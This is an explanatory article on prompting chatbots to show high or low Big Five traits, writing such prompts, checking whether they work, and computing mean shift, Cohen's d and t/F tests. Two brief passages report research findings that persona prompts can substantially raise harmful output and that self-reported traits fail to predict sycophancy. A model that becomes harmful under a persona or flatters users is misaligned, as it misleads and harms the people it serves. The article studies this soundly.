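# Prompting chatbots to show high or low personality traits, and testing whether it works

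## What trait prompts and manipulation checks are

A trait prompt is text in a chatbot's instructions that tells it to show a high or low level of a personality trait. For example, a developer might tell one copy of a holiday-planning chatbot to be extremely outgoing and another to be extremely reserved. If a user asks about a weekend in Lisbon, the outgoing copy might answer with exclamation marks, ask who else is coming, and suggest a group food tour followed by a late bar. The reserved copy might use three plain sentences to suggest a flight, a quiet guesthouse and a museum that opens at ten. The model, the task and the user's question are the same for both copies, which differ only in a few lines of instructions.

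Researchers call the two copies the high condition and the low condition. Extraversion, the trait the instructions aim at, is the target trait. A third copy with the same travel instructions but no mention of personality can serve as a baseline, showing how the chatbot behaves by default.

Psychologists use the term "manipulation check" for a test of whether the instructions had the intended effect. For chatbots, the result depends a good deal on who or what does the checking. A prompt can move a chatbot's answers to a personality questionnaire across almost the whole scale while the people who use the chatbot barely notice a difference.

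### System prompts

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict which words come next. A developer usually puts a chatbot's standing instructions in a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. For the travel planner, the system prompt would describe the job (ask for dates and budget, then suggest an itinerary), and the trait prompt would be a paragraph within it. The model produces each reply as a continuation of the system prompt, the conversation so far and the latest message. The trait prompt doesn't change the model itself, so if the developer deletes that paragraph, the next conversation starts from the baseline again. Style menus in commercial software can work the same way. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Code, a programming assistant,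 Anthropic explained that choosing an output style directly modifies the system prompt.

The main alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on dialogues that display the personality they want. Chang, Hung and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies in *A Review on Shaping Chatbot Personalities via Large Language Models* and found both methods in use, along with rarer ones that adjust the model's word probabilities or edit its stored knowledge. Prompting is easy and needs no retraining, but the results depend heavily on the model's ability, and the tone can become inconsistent when the prompt contains no examples. Fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

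Prompting is often the only practical way for researchers to give a chatbot a personality, because they can't access the model's internal parameters. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026), a study of travel-planning chatbots, cites a count of papers from CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Of the 153 papers from 2020 to 2024 that worked with language models, 130 used closed models of the GPT family, which don't give researchers that access.

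### The Big Five

Most of this research describes personality with psychology's Big Five, the broad traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait is a continuum, and most people fall somewhere in the middle. The definitions in the table follow Rahman and Desai. The examples of behaviour are invented to show how the travel planner might act at each end of a trait.

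| Trait | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (curiosity, creativity) | Suggests an odd route, a small museum and food the user has never tried | Keeps to the famous sights and a familiar hotel chain |
| Conscientiousness (organisation, diligence) | Checks dates and opening hours and lays the plan out day by day | Offers a loose list and loses track of the budget |
| Extraversion (sociability, energy) | Chats, enthuses, proposes group activities | Gives short, quiet answers and no small talk |
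| Agreeableness (cooperation, warmth) | Thanks the user and accepts changes gladly | Calls the user's idea a bad one and argues the point |
| Neuroticism (anxiety, distress) | Frets about missed connections and doubts its own advice | Treats a cancelled flight as routine and gives the next step |

Some of these differences are easier to show in a holiday plan than others. Extraversion affects nearly every sentence, but neuroticism may not appear until something goes wrong with the trip, so a user whose conversation goes smoothly may have little to judge it by.

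### How an inventory produces a score

Psychologists measure a trait with an inventory, a standard questionnaire made of short statements. The respondent rates each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the score for a trait is the average of the ratings for its statements.

Some statements describe the low end of the trait, so the scorer has to reverse the answers to them by subtracting each one from 6. For example, the BFI-2-XS, a 15-item questionnaire with three items per trait, has the conscientiousness items "Tends to be disorganized", "Has difficulty getting started on tasks" and "Is reliable, can always be counted on", as listed by UC San Diego. The first two need reversing. If a chatbot with a high-conscientiousness prompt answers 1, 2 and 5, the reversed answers are 5, 4 and 5, and the score is 14 divided by 3, or 4.67. A scorer who forgot to reverse would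 get 2.67 and conclude that the prompt had very little effect.

Reversed items also give some protection against a respondent that agrees with everything. If it answers 5 to all three of those statements, reverse scoring turns the answers into 1, 1 and 5, which average 2.33, so blanket agreement is not scored as extreme conscientiousness.

Five inventories come up repeatedly in the research on trait prompts:

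- The BFI-2, by the psychologists Christopher Soto and Oliver John, has 60 items and divides each trait into three narrower facets.
- The BFI-2-XS is its extra-short form, with the 15 items described above.
- The IPIP-NEO-120 has 120 items from a public-domain collection, the International Personality Item Pool.
- The Mini-IPIP draws 20 items from the same collection, four for each trait.
- The NEO-FFI is a commercial questionnaire with 60 items.

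An inventory's length matters less for chatbots, which can answer 120 questions quickly, than for a person who has just spent ten minutes planning a trip with a chatbot. Both can fill in the BFI-2, because its statements have no subject and a researcher can begin them with "I am someone who" or "The chatbot is something that", with small changes to the wording. The chatbot's answers about itself give a self-report score, and the person's answers about the chatbot give a perceived score. Both scores run from 1 to 5, so they are easy to confuse.

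Trait names can also cause confusion. Some studies score neuroticism, and others score the same trait in reverse, as emotional stability. On a 1 to 5 scale, emotional stability equals 6 minus neuroticism, so a neuroticism score of 4.5 is an emotional stability score of 1.5. A chatbot "high" on this trait is therefore anxious in one paper and calm in another, and a reader who sees "all five traits set to high" needs to check which is meant. The BFI-2 labels neuroticism Negative Emotionality and openness Open-Mindedness, according to Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* page.

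Researchers disagree about what a chatbot's score on a personality questionnaire means. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with six features that psychologists expect of a personality trait, including stability over time, consistency across situations and influence on behaviour, and concludes that models fully meet none of them. Some questionnaire items also hardly make sense for a chatbot, which has no belongings to leave lying around. Together, these points are a strong objection to the claim that a chatbot has a personality. They matter much less for research on trait prompts, which needs only the weaker claim that a given instruction changes what the chatbot produces. In fact, part of the paper's evidence against stable traits is that models readily change their answers when a prompt assigns them a personality.

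### From scripted agents to prompted models

People saw personality in conversational programs long before anyone could prompt for it. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA used simple pattern matching to turn users' statements into questions. His secretary knew its limits but still asked to be left alone with it. Clifford Nass and colleagues later found in experiments that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers. In one experiment, extraverted users preferred an extraverted voice interface, though the effect was weaker with a text-only interface.

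Researchers who wanted an introverted or extraverted chatbot then had to write one by hand. According to Rahman and Desai, Völkel and colleagues scripted extraverted, introverted and neutral versions of a chatbot. The versions gave identical information and differed only in phrasing, including length, emojis, exclamation marks and how much the chatbot disclosed about itself. Users in this line of work could reliably tell such extremes apart, but a convincing introvert was hard to create with text alone.

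Language models made the scripts unnecessary. Several teams showed that a prompt with trait adjectives such as "talkative" could move a model towards either end of a trait, and later work set all five traits at once. Someone who writes both versions of a script knows that they differ only in phrasing, but a model told to be reserved may leave out the hotel recommendation along with the exclamation marks. So checking the result matters more for prompted chatbots than it did for scripted ones.

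Experimenters use trait prompts to vary a chatbot's manner while keeping the task the same, for instance to see whether people trust an outgoing adviser more than a reserved one. Some also use prompted models as stand-ins for human participants with different personalities. Product designers have commercial reasons to use trait prompts, since the benefits that Chang and colleagues list from earlier studies include more believable chatbots, better relationships with users and greater engagement. Studies that Rahman and Desai cite found that giving a model a persona, a character to play, can substantially increase harmful output, so a safety tester would want to know whether an instruction as mild as "be disagreeable" has a similar effect.

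Consumer products also have versions of this. As of late 2026, ChatGPT users can pick a preset personality such as Friendly, Efficient or Cynical, and can turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down with the settings described in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Amazon offers four styles for its Alexa+ assistant (Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy). But Anthropic announced in *Styles are moving to skills* that it would remove Claude's Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets and let users describe the style they want in their own instructions.

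### What a manipulation check tests

In experimental psychology, a manipulation check is a separate measurement that tests whether a treatment changed what the experimenter meant it to change. For example, an experimenter who wants to know whether anxiety makes people seek company cannot set anxiety directly, so they have to try to frighten some of the participants, which may not work. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) point out in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that a film meant to frighten participants may seem silly to them, and that a sad film may also make them hostile towards the experimenter for showing it.

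The two problems with the films call for different checks. Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, distinguish a check of effectiveness, which tests whether anxiety rose, from a check of validity, which tests whether fear or some other state changed as well. Psychologists routinely check effectiveness. Checking validity is harder because the experimenter has to measure states that the film wasn't supposed to change. *Making inferential leaps*, a paper on experimental method, also says that a good treatment should change the intended construct "and only that construct".

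Most manipulation checks involve asking participants a question rather than observing what they do. Hauser and colleagues reviewed 614 empirical papers from five psychology journals and found manipulation checks in 204 of them, 188 of which used verbal checks. They also warn that the question can itself alter participants, for example by drawing attention to a feeling that would otherwise have passed. This is mostly not a problem with chatbots, since a researcher can give the inventory to a fresh copy with the same prompt and leave the copy that talks to users untouched. It can still affect the human users, because someone who has just rated a chatbot's warmth may answer the next question, about trust, differently.

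In a chatbot experiment, unlike in the frightening film example, researchers must also decide whether to check the chatbot or its users. If the experiment is about users' trust, the treatment is whatever users experience in the conversation. A chatbot that scores 5 for extraversion on an inventory has not delivered that treatment if users find it quite ordinary.

### Five claims inside "the prompt works"

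A paper that reports a successful trait prompt may be making any of five claims.

1. The chatbot's questionnaire answers change. The researcher gives the same inventory to the high and low conditions and compares the self-report scores. This is the cheapest test, and it comes close to being circular: a chatbot whose instructions describe it as outgoing can score high on "outgoing" by repeating its instructions.
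2. The wording of its replies changes. Here the evidence is the text of conversations, which a word-counting program, an outside reader or a judge model (a language model that rates personality) can score.
3. Users notice. The people who used the chatbot give perceived scores, and these differ between the conditions. A real change in wording may be too slight for someone who sees only one version and is busy with a task.
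4. Only the target trait changes. A prompt for extraversion might also make the chatbot seem kinder or less careful. Such an unintended change is called spillover, and a researcher can find it only by measuring all five traits.
5. Decisions change. The outgoing planner books a different hotel, takes a bigger risk or gives way sooner in an argument, where a change of style alone would have left the choice as it was.

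None of the five guarantees another. The largest gap is between questionnaire answers and decisions, and the evidence Zierahn and colleagues collected on it is mixed. Some studies found that prompted personality affected moral choices or risk-taking. Others found that a model's self-reported traits did not consistently predict its honesty, social bias or sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

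Which claims matter depends on what the prompt is for. Someone who uses chatbots to simulate human participants needs the prompt to change the chatbot's decisions, because a simulated introvert who differs from an extravert only in punctuation is of little use. A company that sells a choice of personalities wants users to notice a change in tone, but would consider a change in decisions a fault. OpenAI, for example, tells ChatGPT users that choosing a different personality doesn't change the chatbot's abilities or safety rules, and that a user who has chosen Friendly and asks for computer code will get ordinary code without added chat.

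## How prompts for high and low trait levels are written

The simplest trait prompt gives only the trait's name. In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) used one-line prompts for comparison, telling a model that it was an agreeable person, for example, or a neurotic one. These prompts don't explain what an agreeable person does, so the model has to rely on its training for that. Other methods supply the detail, using psychologists' word lists, a description that a language model writes, or rules about style.

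### Adjectives with qualifiers

Psychologists derived the Big Five largely from adjectives. They assumed that everyday language has words for the personality differences people care about, an idea called the lexical hypothesis. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg listed 70 adjectives in opposed pairs, such as silent and talkative. When people use these adjectives to describe personality, their ratings cluster into the five traits.

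Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, turned Goldberg's list into a prompting method. They matched the adjectives to the five traits and to the 30 narrower facets that their inventory measures, and a trained psychometrician wrote more where the list had gaps. The finished list has 104 adjectives in 52 pairs, including nine pairs for extraversion and twelve for openness. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

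Each pair yields nine levels, because the researchers added qualifiers of the sort that ordinary rating scales use. For talkativeness, the levels are:

1. extremely silent
2. very silent
3. silent
4. a bit silent
5. neither silent nor talkative
6. a bit talkative
7. talkative
8. very talkative
9. extremely talkative

A prompt applies one level to a whole set of adjectives. At level 7 of extraversion, the self-description is "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous". At level 4, it describes someone a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic and so on. The prompt tells the model to respond in a way that matches the description, which also includes a short biography of an invented person, made up of a few unrelated facts such as a liking for gardening. Five traits at nine levels make 45 profiles, and combining each with 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts for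 each model. Prompts that set all five traits at once used only levels 1 and 9, which gives 2⁵ = 32 profiles.

The biographies were included to produce varied questionnaire answers, but they are a drawback in a working chatbot. Rahman and Desai object that backstories undermine the chatbot's role, and a travel planner that mentions its mother's job at a bank would probably puzzle its users.

Software that stores a personality as numbers can also use the nine phrases as a conversion table. If extraversion is set to 7 on a settings page, a program can look up the phrase for level 7 and write it into the prompt. *LMLPA* (2024), a paper on assessing the personality in a model's language, has a list of 50 pairs of opposite adjectives and a shorter table of five steps, from "very" plus one adjective to "very" plus its opposite. For neuroticism, the list treats calm and relaxed as the positive end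 and angry and tense as the negative end, so a program that converts a high neuroticism number into "very" plus the positive word will produce a very calm chatbot.

Dividing a trait into more levels may not produce equally fine differences in behaviour. Serapio-García and colleagues found that questionnaire scores followed the nine levels closely in eleven of twelve models. But *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025), which looked at texts that models wrote, concluded that two-valued trait scores are more sensible for prompts, because most models struggle with subtler differences. These findings can both be true, because a model can turn "extremely silent" into a 1 on a rating scale and "a bit silent" into a 2, but it's much less obvious how a holiday plan should differ between those two levels.

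### A template with six slots

In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts for chatbots that would perform tasks with real users. They fitted the adjectives into a template with six slots and used no biographies. The examples in the table are invented, but their adjectives come from the 104-word list.

| Slot | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The chatbot's job | A travel planner |
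| Level | High or low | Low |
| Domain | One Big Five trait | Extraversion |
| Profile | Five adjectives, each after "extremely" | Extremely silent, extremely introverted, extremely inactive, extremely timid, extremely unenergetic |
| Objectives | The main task | Help the user plan a trip |
| Additional information | Guidance specific to the task | Ask about dates and budget before suggesting anything |

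The prompt starts with the role, the level and the trait, followed by the adjectives and then the longer task instructions. The last sentence repeats the trait and tells the chatbot to let the level and the adjectives guide its questions and responses. Zou and colleagues added this repetition to keep the chatbot's behaviour consistent throughout the conversation.

Each chatbot received instructions for only one of the five traits. For each end of each trait, high and low, the team drew ten random sets of five adjectives, which gave 100 trait descriptions. Combining these with five tasks produced 500 chatbots.

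### Descriptive portraits

A model may do better with a description of how someone behaves than with an adjective for that person. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write such descriptions, using a three-step method they called Personality Prompting.

1. The researcher writes the one-line prompt that names the trait.
2. The researcher replaces the name with keywords from psychological studies. For extraversion these are words like outgoing and energetic. For the low end, a language model supplies the antonyms.
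3. The model that will play the part reads the keywords and writes several short sentences about a person who has these traits. This portrait then goes into the prompt, along with the situation and the question.

For the travel planner, a portrait might describe someone who strikes up conversations with strangers at the airport and hates eating alone. The team worked mainly with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Portraits raised its questionnaire scores for neuroticism well above what one-line prompts achieved, but had little room to raise conscientiousness, where the one-line prompt had already brought scores almost to the top of the scale.

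A weakness of portraits is that the researcher doesn't choose what goes into them. If the model associates extraversion with being kind and a little disorganised, the prompt can end up describing those traits too. A researcher can read the portrait and cut those sentences, but then having the model write it is somewhat less convenient.

### Trait Modulation Keys

Rahman and Desai wanted to set all five of a chatbot's traits at once, including at a middle level, which earlier work had mostly neglected. Their Trait Modulation Keys contain two blocks of text for each combination of trait and level.

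The personality key describes the character. For high agreeableness, it begins "You are trustful, kind, considerate, and warm" and adds a sentence about being cooperative and helpful. The wording for the high and low levels comes mostly from established adjective lists. Those lists have no words for the middle of a trait, so Rahman and Desai based the medium descriptions on research into how people with average or flexible trait levels behave.

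The style cues key tells the chatbot how to write. For high agreeableness, it has ten rules, including softening suggestions with phrases like "You might consider", asking permission before correcting the user, using "let's" and "we", and closing with a friendly line. The rules draw on studies of how personality shows in people's language. Rahman and Desai added them because traits set by adjectives alone can show clearly in questionnaires but inconsistently in ordinary writing.

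Five traits, three levels and two kinds of key make 30 keys, which combine into 3⁵ = 243 personalities. The experiment with users covered only three of these, with all five traits low, all medium or all high. The fifth trait is emotional stability, so "all high" includes being calm. Rahman and Desai defend testing only these three by noting that the traits tend to rise and fall together somewhat in people. However, this means nobody can trace a difference between the three chatbots to a single trait.

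The rest of their prompt keeps the task constant. It sets out a fixed sequence of planning steps, from the traveller's priorities to a time-stamped itinerary, bans any mention of prices and limits each message to one question mark. It also requires an opinion after each step and a short emotional reaction at the end of every reply. These last two rules give the chatbot a chance to express its personality, which a purely factual exchange about hotels might not.

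### Optimised self-reflections

A program can also revise a prompt repeatedly and keep the versions that work best. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) do this in *IROTE* because they think other prompts often cause only "superficial elicitation", in which a model gives the right questionnaire answers but doesn't really show the trait when it writes a story or discusses a controversial topic.

Their prompt takes the form of a self-reflection, a short first-person text about what the model supposedly tends to do. One for the value of security includes the line "I mediate conflicts to maintain harmonious team dynamics". The method looks for the reflection *e* that maximises

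TC(*e*, *E*) + β · I(*v*; *y* | *x*)

The first term rewards compactness. *E* is a set of ten candidate reflections, and TC (total correlation) is the sum of the information *e* shares with each candidate, minus the information it shares with the whole set. A detail found in only one candidate is added once and subtracted once, so it contributes nothing, while a detail common to all ten is added ten times and subtracted once. The second term rewards effect, measured by how much the model's responses *y* to tasks *x* reveal about the trait *v*. The weight β balances the two terms, and Bai and colleagues set it to 1.

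Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a language model, so the program estimates them from samples. GPT-4o writes the first ten candidates, and then each round goes like this:

1. The model produces three examples of behaviour to go with each candidate reflection.
2. It rewrites the current reflection in several ways, and the program keeps the version that best accounts for the candidates and their examples.
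3. With that version in its prompt, the model answers each of a small set of task questions six times, and an evaluator scores how strongly each answer shows the trait.
4. The model writes new candidates, and the program keeps the one with the highest score for the next round.

After five rounds, the resulting text is at most about 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Averaged over questionnaires and other tasks, the optimised reflections scored higher than the other prompting methods on all three models in the study, though on GPT-4o they led the next-best method by only about one point out of 100.

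The method is less suited to comparing high and low conditions, because Bai and colleagues report only attempts to raise a trait. Someone who wanted a reserved chatbot would have to write a description of reserve and treat it as a separate trait. A prompt that a program has tuned against an evaluator will also tend to score well with that evaluator, so a manipulation check needs a different evaluator. Bai and colleagues partly deal with this by tuning their Big Five reflections on one questionnaire, the BFI, and testing them on its successor and on story writing.

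### A worked pair

These invented prompts show how a high and a low condition might look for the travel planner. They loosely follow the six-slot template. Bold type marks the words that express the trait.

High extraversion:

> You are a travel planner. **You are extremely outgoing, extremely talkative, extremely lively and extremely assertive.** Help the user plan a weekend trip. Ask for their dates, budget and interests. Then recommend one flight, one place to stay and three activities, and give a reason for each. Point out anything the user needs to book in advance. Keep the itinerary between 150 and 200 words. Do not describe your own personality. **Stay outgoing, talkative, lively and assertive in every reply.**

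Low extraversion:

> You are a travel planner. **You are extremely reserved, extremely quiet, extremely low-key and extremely unassertive.** Help the user plan a weekend trip. Ask for their dates, budget and interests. Then recommend one flight, one place to stay and three activities, and give a reason for each. Point out anything the user needs to book in advance. Keep the itinerary between 150 and 200 words. Do not describe your own personality. **Stay reserved, quiet, low-key and unassertive in every reply.**

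The high and low prompts must be identical except for the sentences in bold, and deleting those sentences gives the baseline prompt. Settings outside the prompt must also match, including the model version, opening greeting and web search access.

Several of the lines that stay the same across prompts are meant to rule out other explanations. Every plan must include one flight, one place to stay and three activities. Otherwise, the reserved planner might leave things out, and users might prefer the outgoing planner for its fuller plans. The planner is also told not to describe itself, because calling itself outgoing would reveal the condition. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* found that 16% of the linguistic patterns in the generated texts came from the prompts. Serapio-García and colleagues were also concerned about models copying the prompt, and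 chose social media posts as their writing task, expecting models to reuse the prompt's adjectives less in that format.

This pair of prompts omits some adjectives on purpose. "Adventurous" is on the standard list for extraversion, but an adventurous planner may suggest different activities, and the pair is meant to vary only the planner's manner. A researcher who wants to know whether personality changes decisions should include the word. "Timid", "gloomy" and "unfriendly" are on the list for the low end, but the prompts omit them because of a problem with what "low" means.

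### What "low" should mean

A low level of a trait can mean that the trait is absent or that its opposite is present. A planning chatbot with little extraversion answers the question without chatting, while one at the opposite pole is reluctant to talk and may apologise for taking up the user's time. The adjective lists mix the two meanings. On the 104-word list, "inactive" and "unassertive" describe the absence of a trait, while "timid" and "gloomy" describe its opposite. Adding "extremely" probably shifts the meaning further towards the opposite, because a chatbot that already makes no small talk can't make less, but it can always become more timid.

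Jiang and colleagues leave this choice to the language model that supplies the antonyms. Rahman and Desai mostly avoid opposed pairs because they think a pair like friendly and unfriendly can be ambiguous. The right choice depends on the research question. A researcher testing whether small talk helps users needs a planner that doesn't make any, while one simulating a shy customer needs a chatbot that acts shy.

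Words for the opposite pole also tend to belong partly to other traits. "Timid" and "gloomy" sound like neuroticism, and "unfriendly" sounds like low agreeableness. Avoiding these words takes deliberate effort. If a program draws five of the nine low-extraversion words at random, as in the method of Zou and colleagues, only 6 of the 126 possible sets contain none of the three, so about 95% of draws include at least one. Language models also seem to treat words from different traits as related. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) examined the probabilities that a model gives to 100 trait adjectives and found moderate correlations across traits, for example between "introverted" and "introspective". Some spillover may therefore be unavoidable with any list.

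### Low traits and plain badness

Many words for low conscientiousness are criticisms. The list in *LMLPA* includes careless, lazy, negligent and irresponsible. The 104-word list describes low agreeableness with words such as dishonest and immoral. Serapio-García and colleagues' sample prompt for the lowest level of openness begins with "extremely unintelligent".

Results are hard to interpret when the prompt for the low end of a trait uses unpleasant words such as "negligent" or "dishonest". If users trust a low-conscientiousness planner less, they may dislike its relaxed attitude to timetables, or they may have noticed that it does the job badly because it was told to be negligent. Low agreeableness raises the same problem, since a planner can be argumentative without being dishonest, and users have good reason to mistrust a dishonest one. For neuroticism, the unpleasant words, such as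 "irritable" and "depressed", are at the high end.

Milder words would solve this problem but could bring in other traits. "Easygoing" and "spontaneous" would both describe a pleasant person who doesn't plan much, but on the 104-word list "easygoing" marks low neuroticism and "spontaneous" marks high openness. It may be better to describe the behaviour in terms of the job, for instance "You sketch a rough plan and leave the times open". That wording describes the trait fairly and doesn't ask for poor work, though it suits only this task and comes closer to dictating the result.

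### Style rules

Style rules make a trait visible, but they can also change the trait's measured score by themselves. If the prompt for high extraversion includes instructions to use emojis and write long replies, a program that scores extraversion partly from emojis and length will give those replies a high score. That result shows only that the model can follow a formatting rule. Rahman and Desai's high-agreeableness prompt has the same problem because it supplies phrases such as "happy to help".

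Such rules can still be justified, because people judge personality partly from style, and a company that wants an outgoing assistant may not care whether the impression comes from a personality description or a rule about exclamation marks. Researchers who do care can separate the two effects by testing four versions of the chatbot: personality description only, style rules only, both, and neither. If the version with only style rules scores as high as the version with both, the description has added nothing that the test can detect. Rahman and Desai's experiment always used the two keys together, so it can't show which one users responded to.

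The length limit in the worked pair ensures that readers aren't just rating length, but it also removes a real part of extraversion, which is talking more. Running the pair with and without the limit would show how much of the effect depends on length.

### Conflicts with the task and with training

Task instructions also imply personality traits, which can conflict with the trait prompt. In the social support task of Zou and colleagues, the chatbot must build rapport and trust and help the user feel understood. This is easy to combine with "extremely kind" but incompatible with "extremely unkind" and "extremely selfish", so the model has to compromise. A weak effect could then mean either that the trait prompt was weak or that the task instructions overrode it.

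The conflict between task and personality can be less obvious. Every version of Rahman and Desai's planner had to deliver a time-stamped schedule from morning to night, which a highly conscientious planner would do without being told. Their prompt at least sets priorities for when the two conflict, with following the personality first and completing the planning steps second. A researcher who reverses that order should expect better itineraries but less pronounced personalities.

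Because developers train chatbots to be helpful and friendly, the chatbots' baseline scores are rarely in the middle of the scale. When Rahman and Desai gave GPT-4o a short inventory 30 times without any trait prompt, it scored the maximum of 5 for agreeableness every time, but only 3.65 for extraversion. A high-agreeableness prompt therefore can't raise the score on that questionnaire, and any difference between the high and low conditions must come from the low prompt, which also has to counteract the model's training. Without a baseline, researchers would miss this and might attribute half the effect to the high prompt.

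### One wording or several

A test of a single prompt tests only that wording. If users like the planner prompted to be "outgoing, talkative, lively and assertive", the cause may be extraversion in general or the one word "lively". Repeating the test can't show which. Rahman and Desai ran their questionnaire 40 times on each of their three chatbots, which shows that the same prompt gives steady results but not what a different wording would do.

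Jiang and colleagues tested whether the wording mattered by having GPT-4 paraphrase their portraits. The paraphrases did about as well as the originals or slightly worse for four of the traits, and equally well or slightly better for neuroticism. Zou and colleagues used ten different sets of adjectives in each condition, so an effect that remains after averaging over them is unlikely to depend on one particular word.

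But all ten sets come from the same list, so they share its faults. Most sets for low extraversion will be a little gloomy, timid or unfriendly, and averaging over them doesn't remove this. A stronger design would add prompts from another source, such as portraits or descriptions of behaviour on the job, and check that the effect holds for those too.

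## Measuring mean shift, variance and effect size

Suppose ten people try the travel planner from the worked pair, five with the high-extraversion prompt and five with the low one. Each person then rates how outgoing the planner seemed, from 1 to 5. Most of the calculations below use these invented ratings.

| Condition | Ratings | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
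| Low | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The mean shift is the high mean minus the low mean, or 4.0 − 2.6 = 1.4 points. It is the easiest result to interpret because it uses the scale's own units. The largest possible shift on a 1 to 5 scale is 4 points, so this shift is about a third of the maximum.

The mean shift doesn't show how much the two sets of ratings overlap. For that, a researcher needs the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far ratings typically lie from their own mean:

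s = √[ Σ(x − mean)² / (n − 1) ]

In the high condition, three ratings equal the mean and two are one point away, so the squared distances add up to 2. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 0.5, whose square root is 0.71. (The formula uses n − 1 because ratings lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, which would otherwise make the spread look too small.)

### Cohen's d

Cohen's d expresses the shift as a multiple of the spread within conditions. It needs a single figure for that spread, the pooled SD, which combines the two variances and gives more weight to the larger group:

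pooled s = √[ ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ] = √[ (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3) / 8 ] = 0.632

d = mean shift / pooled s = 1.4 / 0.632 = 2.21

A d of 2.21 means that the ratings in the two conditions barely overlap. Pairing every rating of the outgoing planner with every rating of the reserved planner gives 25 pairs. The outgoing planner has the higher rating in 22, and the other three are ties.

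In small samples d tends to come out too large. Hedges' correction reduces it:

g = d × [ 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9) ] = 2.21 × 0.903 = 2.0

With 100 people the correction would take off less than 1%.

Han and Lee use the same ratio, which they call manipulation intensity, to describe experiments on people. It is the difference between conditions divided by the individual differences that remain within each condition. A frightening film raises some people's anxiety more than others', so some spread always remains. Han and Lee's computer simulations covered intensities from d = 1.16 to about 6.1, plus an idealised case in which everyone in a condition ends up exactly alike. That case is unrealistic for people, but chatbots can come close to it.

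### The t and F tests

The usual test of whether a shift could be due to chance is a t-test. Welch's version doesn't assume that the two conditions have the same variance:

t = mean shift / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) = 1.4 / √(0.5/5 + 0.3/5) = 1.4 / 0.4 = 3.5

The denominator, 0.4, is the standard error, which measures how much the shift would vary if the researcher repeated the study with new people. If the prompts made no difference, a t this far from zero would occur in about one in a hundred studies. Unlike d, t grows with the number of ratings. With 100 people per condition and the same means and SDs, t would be nearly 16 but d would still be 2.2, so a large t alone doesn't show that the prompts had a large effect.

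Many papers report a one-way F instead, from an analysis of variance. It divides the variance between conditions by the variance within them. The average of all ten ratings is 3.3, and each condition's mean is 0.7 away from it:

F = [ Σ nⱼ(meanⱼ − overall mean)² / (k − 1) ] / [ Σ (nⱼ − 1)sⱼ² / (N − k) ] = 4.9 / 0.4 = 12.25

Here k is the number of conditions and N is the total number of ratings. With two conditions, F is the square of the t computed with the pooled variance, so the two tests give the same answer. The groups in this example are the same size, so Welch's t equals the pooled t, and F = 3.5² = 12.25.

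Statisticians also use the letter F for a different statistic, the ratio of the two conditions' variances, which is 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 in the example. This ratio doesn't measure whether the means differ. If everyone had rated the outgoing planner exactly 1.4 points lower, the two means would be identical and the ratio would still be 1.67. The ratio can show that one prompt gives less consistent results than the other, but it can't show that a trait prompt worked.

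### How a tiny variance inflates d

If every rating were a tenth as far from its group's mean, the high scores would be 4.0, 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0, and the low scores would be 2.64, 2.54, 2.64, 2.54 and 2.64. The means would stay the same, so the shift would still be 1.4 points, but the pooled SD would fall to 0.063 and d would rise from 2.2 to about 22.

Effect sizes this large do occur when chatbots answer questionnaires. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) prompted GPT-5 to be an extraverted or an introverted discussion partner and gave each version the BFI-2 ten times. The extraverted version scored 5.00 every time, and the introverted one averaged 1.27 with an SD of 0.34. This gave a d of 15.44, more than twice the strongest realistic case in Han and Lee's simulations.

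The shift behind that d is impressive, at 3.73 out of a possible 4 points. But d depends heavily on how consistently the introverted version answered. If its SD had been 0.17, d would have been about 31, and if each version had given the same answers every time, d would have been undefined because the formula divides by the SD. A d of 15 is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the means and SDs.

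### Where the variance comes from

Scores within a condition can differ for several reasons:

- **Sampling randomness.** A model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt and question can produce different replies. Developers can turn most of this off.
- **Adjective set.** "Extremely lively" and "extremely assertive" both belong to extraversion but may lead to rather different planners.
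- **Scenario.** A cancelled flight gives an anxious planner more to be anxious about than a simple museum booking does.
- **User.** Someone who jokes with the planner is likely to get more jokes back.
- **Rater.** Two people can read the same conversation and give it a 3 and a 4.

A questionnaire given repeatedly to one prompted chatbot includes only the first of these. Ratings by users can include all five. The same prompt could therefore produce the same 1.4-point shift on both, with a d of 22 on the questionnaire and 2 among users. Users would have noticed the whole effect, but their d would be lower because their ratings varied more than the questionnaire scores. Comparing only the d values would wrongly suggest that users had missed most of the effect, so the shifts are a better starting point for comparing two kinds of test.

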